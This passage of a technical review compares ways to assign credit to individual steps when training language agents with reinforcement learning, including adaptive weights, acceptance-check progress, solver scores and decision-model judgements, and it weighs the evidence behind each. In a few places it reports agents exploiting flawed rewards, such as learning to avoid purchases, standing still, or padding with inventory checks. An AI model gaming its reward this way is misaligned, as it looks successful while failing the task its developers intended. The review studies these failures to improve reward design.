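The number c measures how surprising the agent's output was under its own probabilities, relative to the average turn in that attempt. An average turn gets λ = 0.75, and a turn twice as surprising gets λ = 1. The reasoning is that when the agent is unsure, its choice of action is more likely to affect the result, so comparing actions is more informative.

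A check on 32 pairs of states gave this some support. When the researchers sampled new actions, two samples differed 18% of the time in the more surprising state of each pair and 10% of the time in the other. Half the pairs showed no difference.

The main experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on household tasks.

| Weight on same-state credit | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole attempts only) | 85.94% |
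| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (same-state credit only) | 84.60% |
| Adaptive | 96.88% |
| Adaptive weights, shuffled among the turns of each attempt | 88.54% |

Shuffling each attempt's adaptive weights among its turns lowered success by more than 8 points. The shuffled weights also did worse than a constant weight of 0.75, which is almost exactly the average adaptive weight. Varying the weight therefore seems to help only when the variation reflects real differences between turns.

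The 3.8-point lead over the best fixed weight is less certain. The adaptive result comes from one training run, and the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation tasks. Halfway through that run, three evaluations of the same checkpoint gave 89.8%, 89.1% and 97.7%, a spread more than twice the lead.

GACA still has hand-set numbers, including the 0.25 in its formula and a discount of 0.95 in the same-state returns. Success was 95.1% when the 0.25 was changed to 0.125 and 95.4% when it was changed to 0.5, so the exact value mattered less than having some adaptation. The sweep covers only the household tasks, so it cannot show whether the formula needs less retuning than a fixed weight in a new environment.

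### Measuring how much the action mattered

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive the weight from the results themselves. They look for the weight w that brings the measured same-state credit as close as possible, in squared error, to the action's true advantage. If attempts that pass through a state are independent, the answer is the share of the variation in returns that comes from the choice of action:

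w = 1 − (average variance among attempts that took the same action) / (variance among all attempts)

Suppose eight shopping attempts reach the same results page. Four open the right product, and three of them succeed. The other four open the wrong product, and one of them succeeds. The variance in success is 0.25 across all eight attempts and 0.1875 within each group of four, so w = 0.25. If the right product always led to success and the wrong one always to failure, w would be 1.

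AdaStep can reduce the penalty on longer attempts without changing the discount. In one of the paper's examples, two attempts reach the same product page and correctly click the requested flavour. One buys the product at step 8, while the other browses further and buys it at step 23. With a fixed weight of 1, the click receives a credit of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. With AdaStep, the credits are 1.07 and 0.35, which implies a weight of about 0.15.

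The weight w would also be small at the start of the redesigned insurance site. If half the attempts take each route, success and failure within the routes account for nearly all the variation in discounted returns, and w is about 0.02. The undiscounted comparison of whole attempts then determines the result, which favours the careful route. But AdaStep does not distinguish between consistent differences in returns that come from success and those that come from speed. If one action always leads to success in 10 turns and another always does so in 20, w is 1 and the discount has its full effect.

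Wang and colleagues tested AdaStep with three models in the household, the store and a set of simple science tasks. In all nine combinations of model and environment, average success was 0.5 to 9.4 points higher than with the fixed weight of 1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average success rose from 92.7% to 97.7% in the household and from 77.6% to 82.4% in the store, and AdaStep beat every fixed weight they tried in both. This is evidence of coefficient transfer, since one formula worked in several environments where other designers have chosen different weights. However, the researchers trained a new agent in each environment and did not change an environment partway through training.

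The formula is least reliable when data are scarce. Even if the choice of product made no difference, chance alone would give an average weight of 1/7 with two sets of four attempts. The formula also needs at least two different actions and two attempts at each. Otherwise, AdaStep falls back on a weight of 1, which is itself a hand-set coefficient. This choice is important, because other fallback values lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's success by up to 5.4 points in each environment, more than AdaStep's gain over the fixed weight.

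A weight can also vary from turn to turn without being learned. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, multiply each turn's return by a weight that rises after responses such as "You open" and falls after "Nothing happens" or a run of unproductive turns. Their agents did well in the household and store environments. But designers wrote the lists of phrases and chose the strength of each adjustment, so an environment with differently worded responses would need new lists.

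### When changing the weights does harm

Adapting a coefficient can also backfire. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) trained a PPO agent to divide bandwidth among the 19 beams of a simulated communications satellite. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms: data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness. A separate system changes the weights when the traffic changes, for example when demand shifts from a city to a disaster zone.

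On unfamiliar traffic patterns, nearly constant weights led to an average data rate of 342 megabits per second. Li chose other weights for each pattern through short trial runs. Switching between these about every 200 steps led to an average of 103, with huge variation between runs. Limiting the switches to one per 1,000 steps and blending the old weights into the new lowered the average to 35.

Li blames PPO's value function (the critic), which learns to predict future reward under the current weights. Suppose a language agent has an 80% chance of success and ten tool calls still to make. At a penalty of 0.01 per call, the critic learns to predict 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the penalty rises to 0.05, the true expectation falls to 0.3, but the critic still predicts 0.7, so both good and bad actions look about 0.4 worse than they are. Subtracting a constant does not remove this error, because it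 depends on how many calls remain. If the weights change again before the critic has adjusted, it may never become accurate.

This mechanism is real, but the experiment is weak evidence for the broader claim that changing weights does harm whatever their quality, because the weights differed in size as well as in how often they changed. The nearly constant weights put at most 0.042 on the switching penalty, while the chosen ones put 0.96 on it for one traffic pattern. Li reports no run that held the chosen weights constant, so the values themselves may have been bad for the data rate. If frequent switching were the whole problem, slowing it down should also have helped.

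On familiar traffic, weights that changed four or five times during training did slightly better than fixed ones, at 343 and 358 megabits per second compared with 331. The differences are within the variation between runs, but there is no sign in these results that occasional changes are harmful.

AdaGamma's critic also had a moving target, because the discount changed throughout training, but it still learned well. Wang and colleagues prove, for a small problem with exact updates, that value estimates can follow a changing discount if each change is small enough. With discounts of up to 0.99 and one-step updates, however, this guarantee is informative only if the discount changes by much less than 0.0001 per update.

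### Does group comparison have the same problem?

Group comparison has no value function that can become outdated. The trainer scores all attempts in a group with the same weights and calculates a new average for each group. If the penalty per call rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the average falls immediately along with the individual rewards. The trainer only has to avoid mixing attempts scored under different weights in the same group.

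The results of GACA and AdaStep fit this account. Both calculate new weights for every batch, hold them fixed while updating the agent, and train successfully without a critic. They test the account only partly, because they change how the trainer estimates credit and leave the rewards unchanged. Li's system did change what the agent was supposed to achieve, but none of these studies switched the reward weights of a language agent trained by group comparison.

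Removing the critic also doesn't make every changing weight safe, as the shuffled GACA weights show. The agent's habits can become outdated even when the scores do not. An agent that has learned to buy after four calls because each call carries a penalty of 0.05 will rarely try a longer search when the penalty drops to 0.01. If no attempt in a group includes the extra check, comparing the attempts cannot show that the check is now worth making.

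## Step rewards that need no training for the task

A trainer that uses adaptive coefficients still has to estimate the value of each turn. In some environments it can measure progress instead, because the checks that decide whether a task is finished also show how much of it is finished. Where no such checks exist, a developer can get step scores from a general model not trained for the task.

### Rerunning the checks after every turn

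AppWorld decides success by running a list of checks on the final state of its simulated apps. ProCredit, the method of Ma and colleagues, runs the same checks after every turn during training. It ignores checks that pass before the agent has done anything, so progress starts at zero:

Φ(t) = checks passed after turn t / number of checks

The step reward is the change in progress, multiplied by a hand-set scale c:

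r(t) = c × (Φ(t) − Φ(t−1)), with c = 0.5

A turn that passes a new check earns a reward, a turn that breaks one loses it, and a turn that only looks something up earns nothing. The score of a whole attempt is the outcome R plus c × Φ(T), where T is the last turn. The trainer compares these scores within a group as GRPO does. It also calculates a return for each turn, without the discount that had hurt the larger models:

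G(t) = R + c × (Φ(T) − Φ(t−1))

It subtracts the average return of all turns in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the whole-attempt advantage.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the other alarms, Gym and Work, turned off. The task has three checks, each worth 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. In attempt A, the agent only reads the list of alarms before declaring the task finished. In attempt B, it makes every change except turning off the Work alarm, and in attempt C it makes all three.

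| Attempt | Turn | Checks passed | Return G | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (fails) | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| B | Set alarm to 06:00 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| B | Turn off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | −0.85 |
| B | Declare finished | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1.02 |
| C (succeeds) | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 1.50 | +1.96 |
| C | Set alarm to 06:00 | 1 of 3 | 1.50 | +1.96 |
| C | Turn off Gym | 2 of 3 | 1.33 | +1.80 |
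| C | Turn off Work | 3 of 3 | 1.17 | +1.63 |
| C | Declare finished | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.46 |

Both turns of attempt A get −1.44. With outcome rewards alone, A and B would have had the same advantage.

Because the return counts everything still to come, a turn's credit doesn't measure that turn's own contribution. In attempt C, reading the list gets more credit than turning off the Work alarm, and a pointless query at the start would get the same high credit as reading the list. Only the drop in credit from one turn to the next reflects what a turn achieved.

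The method matters most when every attempt fails, because outcome rewards then give no training signal. If the group contained only A and B, ProCredit would still give about +0.9 to setting the alarm in B. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels c in the whole-attempt part of this signal, as it did the small weight on prediction rewards that made household agents stand still. Ma and colleagues argue that their reward is safer because an agent can raise it only by changing the apps, not by getting better at predicting something easy.

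### Results on familiar and unfamiliar apps

AppWorld's harder test set has 417 tasks and includes apps that were absent from training. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that agents completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Best of four outcome-only methods, including GRPO | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
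| Progress added to the attempt's score only | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| ProCredit | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

ProCredit led at every model size, but its lead over the best outcome-only method was clear only for the smallest model. On the ordinary test set, it led by 4.1, 1.2 and 0.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models fail less often, so there is less to learn from partial progress. Among the training groups where every attempt failed, 55% of the 4B model's groups contained attempts that had made different amounts of progress, compared with 39% of the 9B model's.

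The method in the third row uses the same attempt scores as ProCredit but gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. It did not consistently beat GRPO, so ProCredit's improvement came from crediting progress to particular turns.

ProCredit measures progress only during training, so the new apps tested what the agents had learned rather than the reward itself. On these apps, its lead over GRPO grew from 5.2 to 6.5 points for the smallest model but shrank from 5.4 to 3.1 and from 3.7 to 1.4 points for the other two models. The benefit therefore carried over at least in part, but ProCredit did not make the agents noticeably more robust to new apps.

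Ma and colleagues also trained agents in ToolSandbox, a conversational tool-use environment that measures success by milestones. ProCredit scored 84.5%, 89.3% and 92.3% at the three sizes, compared with 81.0%, 85.7% and 89.9% for GRPO. The test had only 21 tasks, so each gap is smaller than one task's share of the score.

### What the checks have to provide

ProCredit needs access to the environment's state, and it needs checks that can run before the task ends. Many coding tasks meet both conditions, since a developer can rerun the tests after every edit. The checks must also pass at different turns. In a shopping task that checks only the final purchase, progress would stay at zero until the last turn, and the method would reduce to comparing whole attempts.

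All checks count equally, however much each matters to the user. If a task has five checks on an alarm's label and one on its time, an agent that gets only the label right scores 83% for progress.

The scale c = 0.5 is also hand-set. Ma and colleagues used it in both environments and report no other values. They prove that for any positive c, every success scores at least 1 point higher than every failure. Unlike a potential-based bonus, the progress reward does not cancel out at the end. They kept the final progress in the score because removing it would again leave no whole-attempt signal in groups in which every attempt fails. They can therefore guarantee that the best policy stays the same only if some policy completes the task every time.

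Suppose an app crashes so often that no strategy is fully reliable. A bold strategy succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise passes no checks. A cautious one succeeds 40% of the time and passes two of three checks when it fails. At c = 0.5, the cautious strategy has the higher expected score, 0.80 against 0.75. At c = 0.2, the bold strategy has the higher expected score, 0.60 against 0.56. A value of c that is harmless in AppWorld, where every task has a known solution, could therefore favour the less successful strategy in a less reliable environment.

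### Scoring moves with a solver

A program that can solve the task can score an action directly, without waiting for a check to pass. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such programs for three games. An action earns +1 if it is among the solver's preferred moves, 0 if it is any other legal move, and −1 if it is illegal. In Sudoku, a wrong digit also earns −1. In Minesweeper, the solver uses the visible clues to calculate the chance that each square hides a mine, so the best available guess earns +1 even if it hits a mine.

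At every position, the agent proposes four actions. The trainer compares their scores and plays one of the best. The trainer uses γ = 0 because the solver has already looked ahead. The table shows the percentage of games won by a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Outcome rewards (GRPO) | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
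| Monte Carlo step estimates | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Solver's step rewards | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

The Monte Carlo estimates probably did badly because the untrained agent almost never won, so nearly all of its sampled continuations scored zero. A solver avoids this problem, but part of its advantage in Sokoban came from comparing actions at the same position and playing the best one. Without these two features, the success rate was 22.6%.

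The accuracy of the step rewards also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues flipped the scores of a random 20% or 40% of legal moves, from +1 to 0 or from 0 to +1, success on Sokoban fell to 14.6% and 16.8% respectively, not far above the result with outcome rewards.

Even step rewards computed by an exact solver can include a preference that isn't part of the goal. The goal in Sokoban is only to get the boxes to their targets, but the solver-based reward gives +1 only to moves on a shortest solution. A safe move on a slightly longer route therefore scores no better than a move that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

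*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which derives rewards from a formal language, describes solvers like these as task-specific verifiers for controlled environments. Nobody has such a solver for a typical website, so Yuan and colleagues tried a stronger language model instead in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The stronger model proposed three reference actions at each turn, and the agent earned +1 for matching one. The stronger model could see the evaluation criteria and a reference solution, so a developer would need both for every training task.

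An agent trained with these rewards on airline and retail tasks succeeded on 46.4% of new airline tasks and 55.3% of new retail tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for an agent trained with outcome rewards. In telecoms, which was absent from training, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model and 13.5% for the agent trained with outcome rewards. But it solved only 4.4% of telecoms tasks in every one of three trials, compared with 7.0% for the untrained model.

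Skills from the games transferred weakly to other environments. A model trained on mathematics and the three games with the solver's rewards completed 16.1% of household tasks, compared with 11.0% for one trained with outcome rewards. In the online store, both models succeeded about 1% of the time.

### One question per environment

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* replaces the solver with a general-purpose decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, the trainer sends it the task and a log of all actions and observations, including whether the attempt succeeded. For every step, it asks whether that step made progress. The answer p becomes a step credit:

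credit = (p − average p in the group) / standard deviation of p

The divisor never falls below 0.1, which stops tiny differences from producing large credits. The trainer multiplies the credit by a weight w and adds the result to the usual advantage. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so extra turns do not reduce the credit of earlier ones.

The researchers added this credit to three methods for training an agent with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the methods, GraphGPO, compares steps using a graph of visited states. Each cell shows the success rates before and after adding the credit.

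| Method | Household, familiar rooms | Household, new rooms | Online store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The credit helped most with GRPO, which has no step-level signal of its own. Most of the store's standard test goals also appear in training, but in single runs on unseen goals, the credit still raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0%. Scoring a full household training run cost less than $20.

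In the store, however, the first version taught the agent to avoid buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored only 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. The average over all steps was 0.20. Comparing every step with that average rewarded searching and discouraged buying, although an agent can't succeed without a purchase. In one pilot run, attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds of training.

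The researchers fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. A purchase that scores 0.15 is below the overall average but above the average purchase, so its credit changes from negative to positive. The credit for a search that scores 0.40 changes from positive to negative. They also reduced w from 1 to 0.3, because the agent had learned to buy late when w was 1.

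To catch the problem before training starts, they recommend checking whether the actions that complete a task score below average in the first batch of attempts. If so, the trainer should compare each action only with others of the same kind. The check would be useful on the insurance site, where an inexperienced agent will often submit a wrong claim and could learn never to submit any.

The paper concludes that step credit "need not be learned: it can be asked for". This holds for the developer's own training run, but someone still has to design the question. The household question lists which moves count as useful, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched. The researchers revised the store question after pilot runs, and the final version counts a search only if the agent then opens one of the results. In single runs, measured partway through training, rewording the household question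 left success in familiar rooms almost unchanged but lowered it from 82.9% to 77.1% in new rooms.

The decision model's judgement mattered. When a simple rule instead rewarded any valid, non-repeated action that had an effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and its success fell well below that of plain GRPO. The researchers do not know what data the decision model was trained on, and both environments are public and popular, so good scores there do not show how it would judge steps on a private website.

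### Comparing a trained model with its starting point

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gets step scores from two versions of a language model, one before and one after general reinforcement learning. Its *progress advantage* for an action a in state s is

A(s, a) = β × log(p_trained(a | s) / p_reference(a | s))

where β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The formula resembles iStar's implicit reward, but it needs no further training on the task.

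The derivation starts from the best policy under such a penalty. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(Q/β), where Q is the expected future reward after the action, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives β log(π/π_ref) = Q − V, where π and π_ref are the action's probabilities under the best policy and the reference policy, and V is the value of the state before the action, including the penalty.

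For example, suppose the reference model chooses equally between two clicks with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. At β = 0.2, the best policy chooses the first click 88% of the time. The formula gives the clicks +0.11 and −0.29, which equal their expected rewards minus the state's value of 0.69. This equality holds even when the next web page or the user's reply is unpredictable, because Q averages over what might happen.

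The paper argues that this approach is needed because reward models trained for one domain often fail in others. Most of the work it cites for this claim concerns chat and mathematics. Shen and colleagues' test of reward models across five text environments also supports the claim, and is more direct evidence for language agents. General post-training covers many kinds of task, so a score derived from it should depend less on any one environment.

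The researchers used the score to choose among eight finished attempts at each task, not to train agents. Compared with picking an attempt at random, this raised average success across four benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% for a Gemma model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for a Qwen model. In a separate test on 100 store tasks, the success rate was 35% with the score, 33% with Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, which the researchers trained specifically for the store, and 31% with random choice. The two-task difference is too small to show that the general score is better, but matching a specialised model without training on the task is useful.

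The formula rates single tokens, so someone still has to choose by hand how to combine those ratings into a score for an attempt. The researchers tried 25 ways to combine them and reported the best one for each setting. The best way to predict failures was to average the highest token score of each step in airline tasks, and to take the lowest token score of the last step in retail tasks. When the researchers used one fixed combination to choose among attempts, the method still had the best average rank of the eight they compared, but its lead was much smaller.

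The method also depends on having the right reference model. In a controlled Sokoban test, using the exact starting model as the reference led to a successful choice for every puzzle. Using an earlier base model, often the only version a developer releases, improved on random choice by just 4.1 points.

### Which changes the scores should survive

If the insurance website adds confirmation pages but keeps the same requirements for a valid claim, ProCredit should cope well. Clicking through the new pages passes no checks, so at γ = 1 it leaves the returns of the other turns unchanged, and new button labels don't affect checks that read the database. A solver would have to include the new pages, or it would count a necessary confirmation click as a wasted move. A decision model can read the new pages, but it might score repeated confirmations as aimless clicking. Progress advantage has no rule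 about length, but averaging over more turns could dilute the effect of one bad step. New labels may be riskier for it, because similar probability ratios were sensitive to wording in Razin and colleagues' tests.

The experiments cover only some of these changes.

| Source of the score | Closest test of a new environment | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance checks | Separate training in AppWorld and ToolSandbox | Formula, c and γ |
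| Solver | Separate training in three games | The scores +1, 0 and −1 |
| Decision model | Separate training in the household and the store | The decision model, but not the question, weight or comparison group |
| Progress advantage | Scoring attempts on several benchmarks | The pair of models, but not the way of combining token scores |

Nobody redesigned an environment and compared the same score before and after. The work on progress advantage comes closest to testing an unchanged scorer, but only for judging finished attempts.

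If the insurer also changes what counts as a valid claim, ProCredit needs new checks. The developer would have to write those anyway, because the outcome reward depends on them too.
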